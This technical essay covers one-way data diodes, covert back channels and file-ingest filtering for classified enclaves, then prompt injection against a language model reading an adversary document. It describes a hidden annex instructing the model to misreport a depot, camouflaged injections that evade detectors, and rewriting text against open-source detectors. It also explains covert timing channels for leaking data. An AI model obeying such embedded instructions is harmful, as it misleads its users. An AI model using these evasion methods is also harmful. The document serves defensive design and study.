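| Design | Back channel | Exact limit on the leak | Reliable delivery | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store and forward | yes | no | yes | 1 |
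| Pump | yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| Upwards Channel | none | not needed | no | not compared |
| Quantized Pump | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Quantized Pump, smallest buffer | yes | yes | yes | 0.4 |

The full-speed Quantized Pump needs a buffer that grows with the square of the low side's maximum sending rate, while the slowest version's buffer grows only in proportion to that rate.

### Receipts, failures and recovery

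NRL's first two prototypes showed how hard it is to produce a reliable receipt. One ran on an ordinary PC and relied on TCP acknowledgements. The receiving computer's network software could send these before the application had stored the message, so the Pump might delete its copy of a message that never reached the application. The other prototype waited for the receiving application's software to confirm delivery. That was more reliable, but writing every message to disk before acknowledging it made the device slow. A receipt that gives the sender more information depends on more high-side software, so an attacker has more places to interfere with the receipt.

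Connection failures can also create a reverse flow. In the design described in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997), the Pump notifies the low side when a connection goes down, so a high-side program can signal by breaking connections. The design limits this by enforcing a minimum time between reconnections and auditing connections that fail often. The paper estimates the remaining leak at roughly one bit per connection in each interval. With 20 connections and a one-minute minimum, that is about 20 bits a minute, enough to reveal one position from the table.

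A power failure also bypasses the random delays. When the backup power supply signals a failure, the Pump immediately sends all its outstanding acknowledgements to the low side. Anyone on the high side who could trigger that signal would have another way to communicate with the low side.

The Pump became a physical device. *The Pump*, a retrospective on its first decade by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, also reports difficulties with manufacturing and certification. Certifiers have much more to check than with a diode, because the 1997 design includes connection tables, recovery procedures and trusted software that communicates with both networks.

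### Two diodes make a loop

Some networks have to send information out as well as bring it in. QinetiQ's *New data diode for fast and secure data transfer* (2018) gives antivirus updates as a typical import and company information for the public as a typical export.

If an organisation installs a diode in each direction on the same network, it loses both the secrecy that an importing diode alone would protect and the integrity that a publishing diode alone would protect. An attack can enter through the importing diode, and stolen data can leave through the publishing one. The publishing diode breaks the Bell-LaPadula rule against writing data down to a less classified level, so secrecy depends on whatever checks the outgoing content.

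Paired diodes are still better than an ordinary two-way cable. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes in its security manual that separate paths make it much harder for an attacker to break in and take information out over the same path. Each direction can have its own filter, and an intruder can't open an ordinary two-way connection through either diode. The US requirement for diodes on high-threat networks covers traffic in both directions, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*.

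The safety of the outgoing side depends on its filter. A filter that accepts any well-formed report could pass one with a key hidden in its wording. Accepting only eight fixed status codes limits each message to three bits, but the timing of messages can carry more information unless the outgoing proxy sends exactly one code at each scheduled time. The same applies to the enclave's intended outlet for results, which needs its own controls.

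### Management, logs and shared equipment

A network diagram may show a single diode while a management computer connects to both proxies. Administrators use this computer to install updates, change settings and read error messages. If it can exchange data with both sides, it creates a two-way route around the diode. The Pump's administrator workstation can reload the list of permitted connections while the Pump is running, so whoever controls the workstation can change who may communicate.

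Exported logs are harder to restrict than acknowledgements because they contain text. File names, error messages and user names can carry secrets, and high-side software may set any of them. If the security team wants to monitor high-side logs in the same place as logs from the unclassified network, it is safer to put the monitoring centre on the high side and send the low-side logs up through the diode. Staff can then see both sets without exporting any logs from the high side.

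Shared storage can undo the separation even if the networks share no cable. If both sides can read and write the same disk, either can leave data there for the other. If they have separate areas on one storage system, a program on the high side can still signal by keeping the system busy or leaving it idle, which a program on the low side can detect by timing its own reads. Virtual machines on one physical computer can signal in the same way by competing for its processor.

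A shared power supply usually offers a narrower channel, but its management software may report load, temperature and faults to the low side. A high-side program can then send data by starting and stopping heavy calculations to change the load. Separate supplies, or at least separate monitoring, remove that path.

### Removable media, people and emissions

Removable media can carry far more than any of these timing channels. A 64 GB USB drive holds as much as a 10-bit-per-second channel could send in about 1,600 years. If staff use the drive to bring files to the high side and then take it back for the next batch, they create a two-way link. Deleting the files first doesn't fix this, because malware could write to parts of the drive that an ordinary file listing doesn't show. A write-once disc that stays on the high side is safer.

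QinetiQ's *SyBard Diode* notes that carrying media by hand is also hard to audit and unsuitable for near-real-time monitoring. QinetiQ sells an alternative, but the point about auditing is probably right.

A person can also carry a covert message without knowing it. In Stevens's early diode system, for example, someone had to take a list of missing transfers back to the low side. If malicious software chose which five transfers out of a hundred to report as missing, the choice could carry about 26 bits, more than enough for a position. The person carrying the list would see only five ordinary serial numbers. Asking the low side to resend the whole batch reduces the message to one bit.

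Finally, information can escape without a connection or a person to carry it. Carrara (2016), in *Air-Gap Covert Channels*, studies unintended communication between systems that are physically and electronically isolated from each other. Such communication can use sound or light, which a diode does not block, so protection depends on shielding, distance and which devices people may bring into the room.

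### A small back channel or none

One argument for accepting a small, measured back channel is reliability. Without acknowledgements, a sender may delete the only copy of a message that never arrived. Moskowitz and Kang also argue that designers can't eliminate covert channels from many practical high-assurance systems, so it makes sense to measure and limit them. And a timing channel is useful only if an adversary can observe it from the low side, which may be difficult.

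But an average rate can be a misleading measure of danger. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it sends a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units. They therefore propose a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits may leak, within what time and with what accuracy. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that would be compromised only by a continuing leak that is fast enough.

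An enclave that holds keys, passwords or target locations belongs in the first group and has a stronger case for having no electronic back channel. Story and den Besten's tests showed that error correction has also weakened the main argument for acknowledgements. Error correction can't help if the receiving computer is off, but the low side can keep its files for a few days and resend them on a fixed schedule. This takes storage and bandwidth, and some files will arrive late. A commander who needs the captured report within minutes may find the delay unacceptable and use acknowledgements, but should then count each one as a deliberate release of information from the high side.

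### Connections to trace before calling an enclave one-way

A diagram of the main data link is a poor basis for calling an enclave one-way. An inspector should follow every connection, including those that people use only for maintenance:

- **Replies:** Switch off the receiving proxy and watch the low side. If anything there changes, find out how the information got back.
- **Other network links:** Trace every cable and radio, including publishing diodes, backup lines and links that belong to another team.
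- **Management:** List every computer that can log in to equipment on both sides, and check for remote access by suppliers.
- **Logs and alarms:** Find where the enclave sends them, who can read them and whether they contain free text.
- **Routine services:** Check clock synchronisation, name lookups, software updates and licence checks. Many of these send requests out before anything comes in.
- **Shared hardware:** Look for common storage, backup systems, processors, printers, and keyboard and screen switches.
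- **Power and cooling:** Check whether monitoring systems report the high side's load, temperature or faults to the low side.
- **Media and repairs:** Record every drive, disc, laptop and sheet of paper that leaves, including failed disks returned under warranty.
- **People:** Ask what staff read out over the telephone, copy by hand or photograph when something breaks.
- **Emissions:** Check which low-side devices are close enough to detect sound, light or radio signals from the enclave.
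- **Results:** Identify every route by which the enclave's answers reach people or machines outside it, and what limits their content and timing.

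## The ingest path: transforming and checking a file before it enters

A diode carries whatever the sending proxy passes to it, including files built to take over the computer that opens them. Cross-domain solutions therefore check and change each file in a series of steps on both sides of the link. These steps and the link make up the ingest path.

The captured report is a PDF, one of the harder formats to make safe. A PDF can hold fonts, images, scripts, links and whole other files, all of which must be interpreted by code called a parser. A mistake in the parser can give an attacker control of the computer. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus describes one such mistake, drawing on a document security programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Suppose an object in a file declares a length of 100 bytes but contains another object that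 declares 400. A badly written parser reserves 100 bytes of memory and then copies in 400, overwriting 300 bytes that belong to something else. If the attacker chooses the extra bytes well, the computer may run the attacker's code.

Inside the enclave, that code could control the server that runs the reading model and use every connection the server has, so the attacker wouldn't need to influence the model.

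### The stages in order

A typical path has eight stages, though products combine or reorder some of them:

| Stage | Where | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | low side | the PDF and a record of its origin | the same PDF, tied to that record |
| Malware scan | low side | the PDF | the same PDF, if the scan finds nothing |
| Conversion | low side | the PDF | plain text |
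| Transfer | the diode | plain text | the same plain text |
| Verification | high side | plain text from the converter | the same text, if every byte fits the format |
| Rebuilding | high side | verified text | a new document, where readers need one |
| Quarantine | either side | any file that a check stops | nothing, until a reviewer decides |
| Human release | high side | the document and a record of its checks | a document the reading model can open |

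### Source check and malware scan

The source check establishes where a file came from. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, requires filters to validate any digital signature or checksum on an incoming file. This keeps out files from strangers and exposes files altered on the way. It does little about the captured report, because the enemy wrote the report before anyone was keeping records, and the technician's signature shows only that this is the file from the laptop.

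The source check can also let an attacker in. A program has to parse a signed message before it can verify the signature. Bratus warns that an attacker without valid credentials can therefore exploit a flaw in that parsing.

The malware scan starts with the filter reading the file's header to find its real type, because file names are easy to fake. The filter then compares the type with a list of permitted types. The Australian Signals Directorate requires scans by several antivirus engines, since one may recognise what another misses. The filter also has to unpack archives, decrypt files, and block anything it cannot inspect. An attacker can build an archive that expands until it exhausts the filter's memory, so unpacking needs limits. Executable programs are first run in a sandbox. New Zealand's rules are stricter. The GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) requires agencies to block all executables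 and active content, such as scripts, from networks classified Confidential or above.

Scanning works best against attacks that somebody has already seen. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is for organisations whose attackers can develop or obtain exploits for unknown flaws and chain several together. Antivirus engines have no signatures for such exploits. The engines also need frequent updates, and the vendor brochure *Secure UK government networks & systems* points out that the update channel is a risk on an isolated network. Scanning on the low side avoids that risk.

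A scanner is also a complex program that parses hostile files. Everfox argues that the more closely a checker examines a PDF, the more complex the checker becomes and the more likely it is to contain a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Everfox has an interest in saying so because it sells an alternative, but the reasoning holds for any checker.

### Conversion to a simple format

The converter opens the PDF, extracts its text and writes it to a new plain text file. This leaves out scripts, fonts and malformed objects, because the plain text format cannot store them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes this as a lossy transformation, whose output has the same meaning as the original but different bytes.

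The Australian rules give the examples of converting PDFs to plain text, Word documents to PDFs, PowerPoint presentations to images and Excel spreadsheets to comma-separated values. These conversions are not equally useful. Converting Word to PDF should destroy an exploit aimed at Word, but PDF is also a complex format, so the result is still hard to check.

Conversion can damage a file's content even if nobody has tampered with it. The captured report's table of road movements may come out with its columns run together, and any map will be lost unless a separate path carries images. If the pages are scans, the converter will misread some characters, and a wrong digit in a grid reference could send the drone to the wrong place. The Australian Signals Directorate advises telling users when filters will alter their data and how this might affect their work.

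### Why designers assume the converter is compromised

The converter is the component most at risk in the path because it must parse the whole original PDF. It is also too large for anyone to be confident that it has no exploitable flaws. Designers therefore assume that a malicious file will eventually take it over, and arrange the later stages to contain the damage. David Tutin, of the security vendor Glasswall, traces this approach, known as "transform and verify", to an older NCSC document, *Pattern for Safely Importing Data*.

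The verifier passes a file only if it fits the definition of the simple format, as the output of a working converter does. A hijacked converter can produce anything, but the high side still accepts only files in this format. Software beyond the verifier therefore has to be safe only for those files. If they contain nothing but short lines of ordinary characters, that software is fairly easy to write.

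This is why conversion comes before verification. A verifier that ran first would need a full PDF parser to check the file, with the same weaknesses as the converter's, and the converter's output would reach its readers unchecked. Moving the converter to the high side would be worse, because an attacker who hijacked it would have a foothold inside the protected network.

A hijacked converter can still do harm with files that fit the format, for example by changing the fuel figures in the captured report or in every genuine report that follows. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that components handling complex data be reset between sessions, so that each session starts in a clean environment. If the reset happens after every file and clears everything, a malicious PDF can corrupt only its own text, which the attacker already wrote.

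The text then crosses the diode. A 40-page report with 2,500 characters a page comes to 100 kB, or 72 packets, compared with about 1,430 for the PDF. The one-way link also prevents an attacker who controls the converter from finding out which files the verifier accepts. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the whole system should likewise give the low side no security-related feedback about a failed transfer. With such feedback, an attacker could submit variations until one got through. The transfer stage can still lose packets, and it does not check or change the content of those that arrive.

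### Checking a simple format completely

A verifier for the captured report's text could enforce three rules:

1. The file is no longer than 500,000 bytes.
2. Every byte is either a line break or one of the 95 printable characters in ASCII, the basic English character set.
3. No line is longer than 1,000 characters.

The verifier reads one byte at a time and keeps two counters, for the length of the file and of the current line. No byte can change the meaning of an earlier one. The verifier needs only a few dozen lines of code, and engineers can prove that it passes exactly the files that obey the rules.

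A PDF is much harder to check. A table gives the positions of its objects, the objects refer to one another by number, and many contain compressed data in further formats. Whether one byte is valid may depend on a number thousands of bytes away. Bratus argues that validity is usually a property of a whole message, so a checker cannot establish it by looking for a few bad bytes. Specifications often make checking harder because they list the sizes and types of fields in machine-readable tables but describe the relationships between fields in English. Programmers then write those checks by hand, often in code that is already using the data. Some files also look different in different programs, so a checker could approve one version of a document while the viewing program displays another.

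DARPA's SafeDocs programme tried to make complex formats more manageable. It produced a comprehensive model of PDF and a collection of about eight million real PDFs for testing. It also developed languages in which engineers can describe a format, and tools that generate a parser from the description. Bratus recommends generated parsers because people who write parsers by hand forget checks. He also recommends that parsers treat every departure from the specification as a fatal error. That deals with malformed files, but a valid PDF can contain a script, so the checker also needs a policy on which valid features to allow.

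Real documents complicate the three rules. A report in Russian or Arabic needs a wider character set, but Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's scripts, includes invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text. A verifier that accepts only a list of permitted alphabets is safer than one that accepts all of Unicode.

Tables allow stricter checks. If the converter puts the road movements into fixed columns, the verifier can require a real date, a whole number of trucks between 1 and 500 and a grid reference within the area of operations. The GCSB recommends similar checks on character sets, lengths and numeric ranges. These checks are mostly syntactic, meaning they test the form of the data. Semantic checks test whether the values make sense together, for example whether a convoy arrives after it departs, but neither kind can establish that the reported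 trucks exist.

A verifier of this kind is a guard. Guards suit fixed-format military messages because every field has a known place and range. The Australian Signals Directorate says the word usually refers to a proxy that filters data leaving a network. Some people also use it for a whole cross-domain solution, although a guard may lack many of the protections that a full solution needs.

### Verifiers in programmable hardware

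A software verifier runs on a processor and usually an operating system. A flaw in the verifier or the operating system could let a malformed file take control of the one component the design depends on. Some vendors therefore build the verifier in an FPGA, a configurable chip also used in some diodes. Its circuits check incoming bytes against the rules and cannot run them as a program. A design error might let a bad file through, but it is much less likely to give an attacker control of the verifier.

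Deep Secure's *Concealed Threat* recommends FPGAs for systems that need the highest assurance, arguing that they protect the verification process. Tutin describes a similar design for Glasswall's product, in which software converts each file and an FPGA checks it before transfer. Both companies sell the technology, but the basic argument doesn't depend on their claims.

Hardware verifiers are best suited to simple formats, because a circuit that checked every feature of a PDF would be very large and hard to test. Anyone who can load a new configuration onto the verifier's chip can also change its rules, so the update route needs as much protection as the verifier.

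### Rebuilding, quarantine and release

Rebuilding turns the verified text into a format that people on the high side can use, such as a new PDF with headings and page numbers. Because the rebuilding software accepts only verified text, it never handles the attacker's original objects. It can still introduce errors, for example by putting a figure under the wrong column heading. A language model can read plain text directly, so the reading model needs no rebuilding stage and the enclave has one fewer program to secure.

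Quarantine holds files that a check has stopped. Under the Australian rules, the filter blocks files that are malicious or impossible to inspect, while suspicious ones wait for review. The GCSB requires the reviewer to be a trusted source other than the originator, so that no one can approve their own malicious file. The danger is that exceptions become routine. A commander may press for the release of a blocked document, and a reviewer who opens it in ordinary software is exposed to the exploit the filter stopped.

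Human release means a person approves a document before anyone on the high side can use it. A knowledgeable person can notice things a format rule would miss, such as a document with no connection to the collection task. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they may do worse when they have more text to review or when documents arrive more often. It recommends tools that reveal hidden content to the reviewer. The release process should also confirm that the document has passed through every filter, for instance by checking a signature from the software that coordinates the filters.

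If 10,000 documents arrive in a day and each takes a person two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 333 hours, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a trustworthy source, which may be an approved person or an approved service, to review and authorise data leaving Secret and Top Secret systems, but it requires review of imports only if they fail a security check. A captured report that passes the automatic checks could therefore reach a model before any person on the high side has read it.

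### Content disarm and reconstruction

Content disarm and reconstruction takes a file apart and builds a clean file from only the permitted elements, usually in the same format. When a PDF is rebuilt as a PDF, readers keep the layout, tables and images that plain text would lose. If the file contains an attachment or an archive, the software has to process every file inside it too.

This convenience weakens the guarantee. The high side still has to open a complex file, which no verifier can check as thoroughly as plain text. If the original PDF hijacks the reconstruction software, that software can write a new malicious PDF. A separate verifier reduces this risk only as far as it can check the output format.

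The Australian Signals Directorate defines the technique as removing elements that don't conform to the file type's specification. But the PDF specification permits JavaScript, so an attacker's script could conform and be left in. A safe configuration needs to remove everything except the features the organisation wants.

Some products only sanitise a file, deleting or altering active content and leaving the rest of the original in place. The GCSB recommends sanitisation for files where conversion isn't appropriate, but ranks it below conversion for security, which is an official judgement rather than a test result. Bratus says that systems needing high assurance should avoid "input sanitization", meaning automatic repairs based on a partial scan, because attackers can get around the repairs or use them to turn harmless input into something malicious. For example, a filter that deletes the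 word "script" once turns "scrscriptipt" into "script". Software that parses the whole file and rebuilds it avoids this mistake, but it still depends on its own parser.

Vendors make broader claims. Deep Secure says that its transformation eradicates secrets hidden in outgoing images as surely as it removes ransomware from incoming documents. The Australian Signals Directorate contradicts the claim about hidden secrets, saying that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data within valid data and that a cross-domain solution can only reduce the capacity of such channels. An independent test of disarm software would run previously unseen exploits through it and count how many still worked. It would also need to measure how much legitimate content was lost, because a product that deleted everything would stop every exploit.

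### British guidance

The NCSC's new guidance, published in May 2026, describes cross domain as a way of managing the risks in an organisation's data flows. It objects to thinking of cross domain as a single appliance that sits between two networks and eliminates risk. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC now describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones of trust.

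The guidance has six design principles. The older set had 13, each describing a protection against a given type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), which explains how the company's products comply with the older set, covers principles ranging from defence against network protocol attacks to patching and component integrity. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that the NCSC no longer recommends the old principles for new end-to-end architectures, but Digital Watch says they will stay in the NCSC's assurance scheme for the medium term. A buyer may therefore find a product assessed against the old principles inside a system designed to the new ones.

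The NCSC is also deprecating its original import and export patterns, including the one that introduced transform and verify. It plans to replace them over time but had not released the new templates as of May. Digital Watch links the revised guidance to more capable attackers, greater exposure of critical infrastructure and the use of AI to find weaknesses. It mentions no flaw in transform and verify, and the reasons for checking a simple format after conversion still hold.

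The Ministry of Defence has its own requirement, *Rule 9*, which makes one architecture team responsible for designing high-threat connections. The rule was last updated in October 2023 and is under review. Interest is also growing outside defence. techUK's *Cross domain* (2026) advertises a briefing with the NCSC on 1 October about using these techniques in critical infrastructure and other high-risk settings.

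### Australian and New Zealand rules

Australia publishes the most detailed of these rules. The June 2026 edition requires a cross-domain solution between any Secret or Top Secret network and a network in another security domain. Agencies must consult the Australian Signals Directorate when planning one and follow any directions it gives. The solution must have isolated paths for imports and exports, with independent filters, and a protocol break at each network layer. All imported files must undergo antivirus scanning, format validation, conversion and sanitisation, although the directorate accepts that some file types don't benefit from conversion. Most of these filtering rules date from March 2022, but the June 2026 edition revised the ones on encrypted files, archives and regular testing.

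Agencies must test the system after configuration changes and at least every six months. Assessors review it at least every two years, and for Top Secret systems they must come from the Australian Signals Directorate or act as its delegates. The directorate's transfer rules also require agencies to verify the complete transfer logs of Secret and Top Secret systems every month.

New Zealand requires validation on networks classified Confidential or above, but only recommends conversion. An agency could meet the requirement by validating a PDF and passing it on as a PDF, but it would have weaker protection than if it had converted the file first.

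### Raise the Bar in the United States

The US requirements, called Raise the Bar, come from the National Security Agency's cross-domain office, whose role the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes. The vendor Green Hills Software says they first appeared in 2018, while another vendor, Mercury, dates the initiative to 2016. A 2023 presentation by De Silva identifies the main document as the 2021 Baseline Release, version 4.1, dated 11 July 2022. The NSA keeps its standards library on Intelink, a government network, so outsiders have to rely heavily on vendors' accounts of the requirements.

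Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* says that the rules on data flow and content filtering have made designs more rigorous but more complex. The company expects this to affect cost and performance, and expects some vendors to leave the market. The extra filters may well be worthwhile, but each contains code that can have its own flaws.

In January 2022, the White House memorandum *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community* gave the NSA's director additional authority over the security of these systems. According to Green Hills Software, it also required agencies to report their progress towards Raise the Bar and any lack of funding that hindered it. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* says that approval also draws on the general federal framework for managing security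 risk and a supplement for cross-domain systems.

### Approving the whole system

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a risk assessment for one cross-domain solution does not automatically apply to another, even if the two share components. A new use can also make an existing installation less secure, so the agency has to assess the change.

Adding a language model is such a change. An agency may have approved a path assuming that analysts would read the documents and judge what they said. If a model reads them instead, that assumption no longer holds, even if the files and filters are the same. The people who approve the system need to know what will read the output and what can act on it.

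### What the filters stop and what they leave intact

These filters were built mainly to stop files from attacking the software that opens them. The consultancy Logiq lists the dangers of an import as exploits of the opening application, active content such as macros, and unexpected formats. The NCSC similarly described the aim of its old import pattern as bringing in information without malware. Converting a file to plain text and checking the result with an independent verifier is a very strong defence against such attacks, because nothing in the enclave opens the original PDF.

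The captured report reaches the reading model as 100 kB of text, without any scripts or malformed objects. The false fuel figures remain because they are valid numbers in valid places, and so does the hidden paragraph in the annex, which consists of ordinary letters and punctuation. Conversion may even have made that paragraph easier to read by discarding the white lettering or tiny font that concealed it on the page.

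Conversion is supposed to preserve a file's meaning, so an instruction written in the text can pass through filters that are working correctly. Conversion was usually enough to protect conventional software, since a text viewer displays an instruction without following it, but a language model may follow it.

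## Why adversary-written text passes the filters

Whether the hidden paragraph in the captured report does harm depends on how the model handles instructions in the text it reads.

### No fixed boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website built a database command by pasting in what a visitor typed, the visitor could type text that the database would run as a command. Engineers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

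David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model breaks its whole input into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, whether they come from the analyst's question or the adversary's document. Developers can put markers around the document and train the model to favour instructions outside them. Both measures make injection harder, but the model reads the markers as tokens too, and the training only makes it less likely to follow instructions inside the document.

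Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of this separation and a way to estimate it. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into the model's architecture, uses the resulting test of 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and some data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to one part or the other. A model scores well if it carries out probes in the instruction part and ignores them in the data part. The score is an average over examples, so unlike the verifier's rules, which hold for every file, it can't guarantee how a model will treat the next sentence an enemy writes.

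Military documents are hard to filter because they are full of orders. If a line tells the enemy's drivers to move 40 trucks to the northern depot by Thursday, the reading model should report it. A filter that deleted every command would delete some of the most useful lines in the report. The annex differs from those lines in its audience and purpose, and no rule about characters or line lengths can test for either.

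### What the ingest path removes and what it keeps

If the path converts the report to plain text, its contents fare as follows:

| Content | What the path does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Macros and scripts | discards them | nothing |
| Metadata, such as the author field | discards it, unless the agency wants it | nothing, or a few chosen fields |
| White, tiny or off-page text | discards the formatting, but may keep the words | often the words, as ordinary text |
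| Invisible or direction-reversing characters | strips them or rejects the file | nothing |
| Visible prose | keeps it | all of it |
| Tables | keeps the entries | the entries, perhaps with columns run together |
| Images | drops them or sends them by a separate path | nothing, or the picture and any writing in it |

A converter can remove hidden text, such as white letters on a white page, by making an image of each page and reading the characters from the image. It can also compare the extracted text with the text stored in the file. A paragraph that appears only in the file is very suspicious. David C gives an example of this type of injection, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

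An adversary can avoid a check for hidden text by printing its text in ordinary black type. Hiding the text only helps the adversary if a person reviews the document closely, which may not happen.

The transfer path cannot remove visible prose, tables and images without removing the material the analysts wanted. Images carry an additional risk because a conversion step such as resizing can change the content that reaches the model.

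### Instructions, false statements and slant

The captured report can mislead the model's users in three ways. Its annex contains a direct instruction for the model to call the southern depot abandoned. Its fuel table contains false statements, which the model may report accurately. The report can also be slanted. Its author might spend three pages on a small delivery in the north and one line on the main store in the south. Even if every sentence were true, a fair summary would make the north look more important.

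Only the direct instruction is prompt injection in the strict sense. A model that repeats a false fuel figure is doing what the analyst asked, so even a model that ignored every injected instruction would still point the drone at the empty northern depot.

A detector that reads only the document cannot reliably remove false statements. Suppose a table says the fuel is in the north. An honest quartermaster could have written it when the fuel was there, or a deception officer could have written the same table when the fuel was in the south. The detector must give the same verdict on identical text, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as satellite images, other reports or the history of the source.

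Slant is even harder to filter, because a slanted document may contain no false sentences. Every author chooses what to include and emphasise, and a filter that blocked one-sided documents would block most of what an enemy army writes about itself. The reading model can at least attribute claims, writing "the report puts 400 tonnes in the north" rather than "there are 400 tonnes in the north". The figure may still be wrong, but the next reader will know that it comes from one enemy document.

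### Injections written in the style of the document

An instruction can be hard to distinguish from a slanted opinion. Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, tested what happens when an injection reads like the text around it. The study used 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general question answering. Each task had a document of 200 to 400 words and a wrong answer that the attacker wanted. Some injections were standard, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. A language model wrote the camouflaged injections, three versions per task, in the document's vocabulary and tone.

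The main detectors were general-purpose language models that received three standard injections and two clean documents as examples. Pai then added three camouflaged injections to see whether they improved detection. Pai also tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

| Detector | Standard injections caught | Camouflaged injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extra examples | 93.6% | 19.4% |
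| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, extra examples | 100% | 90.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3's result is the least informative. Meta built it to recognise harmful material such as violence and hate speech, which these injections don't contain. Pai also had to test it on substitutes for the camouflaged texts because the originals were missing from the experiment's logs.

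The Llama detector also labelled 118 of its 122 misses clean with high confidence, so sending only the doubtful cases to a person would have caught few of them. Camouflage made the attack less effective against the Llama agent, which followed 18.9 per cent of standard injections and 11.8 per cent of camouflaged ones, but more effective against the Gemini agent, which followed 55.4 and 65.9 per cent. Both models are old by late 2026, and the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones.

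Pai's published sample of a camouflaged injection is a passage about rising costs that concludes the right recommendation is to sell the shares. It contains no instruction, and an honest analyst could have written it. By the strict definition it is closer to slant than to injection, so a detector that passes it is not obviously wrong. The resemblance also casts doubt on the 90.4 per cent figure, because Pai's metrics don't include false alarms, and a detector that has learned to flag confident professional opinions may flag many honest ones.

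### Detection rates depend on the kind of text

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo contains the kind of records an office or banking assistant retrieves, τ-bench contains customer-service database records, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless inputs. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that overall accuracy is a poor guide because a detector with a good score may still block too much legitimate material to be usable.

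These are the proportions of injections that four of the detectors caught:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

Of the three benchmarks, BIPIA is the closest to a captured document. PIGuard performs best on it, but its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Sheltron is second and misses over 40 per cent of the attacks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form, and that having seen the wording of an attack helps little if the surrounding text is new. An agency therefore can't choose a detector from a published ranking, and needs to plant test injections in its own captured documents and count how many each detector catches.

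All of Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, so the detection rates are upper limits for an enemy who adapts. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports that his own tool, using only pattern matching, caught about 92 per cent of injections that openly override earlier instructions but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtle ones. Another of his detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none once the attacker knew how it scored text. In a separate adaptive test, a combination of several detectors caught all 20 attacks, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

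Munirathinam assumes an attacker who has the detector's source code, which is realistic if the detector is open source. An enemy can download the detector and rewrite the annex on their own computer until it passes. The diode hides the verdict on the real submission, but the enemy doesn't need it if the agency runs the same detector with the same settings.

### How often current models follow injections

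An injection that passes the detector still has to work on the reading model, and developers report large improvements in resistance. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives the model 97.13 per cent for resisting indirect injection and 99.99 per cent for direct injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for finding weaknesses, says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reports a 31 per cent hijack rate for a browser agent before safeguards engaged. The companies use different tests, so these figures don't show whose model is safer.

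Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily help it resist them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers retrained a small model on attacks from two automated tools. Up to 19 of 40 test attacks succeeded against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, compared with at most 11 against the version trained on 4,282. The researchers think the larger set consisted mostly of the same few tricks reworded.

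The security company Gray Swan independently tests how often different AI models fall to an injection within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell 64.7 per cent of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Open-weight models are convenient for an isolated network because an agency can run them on its own machines without the developer's involvement, but they may also be the easiest to hijack.

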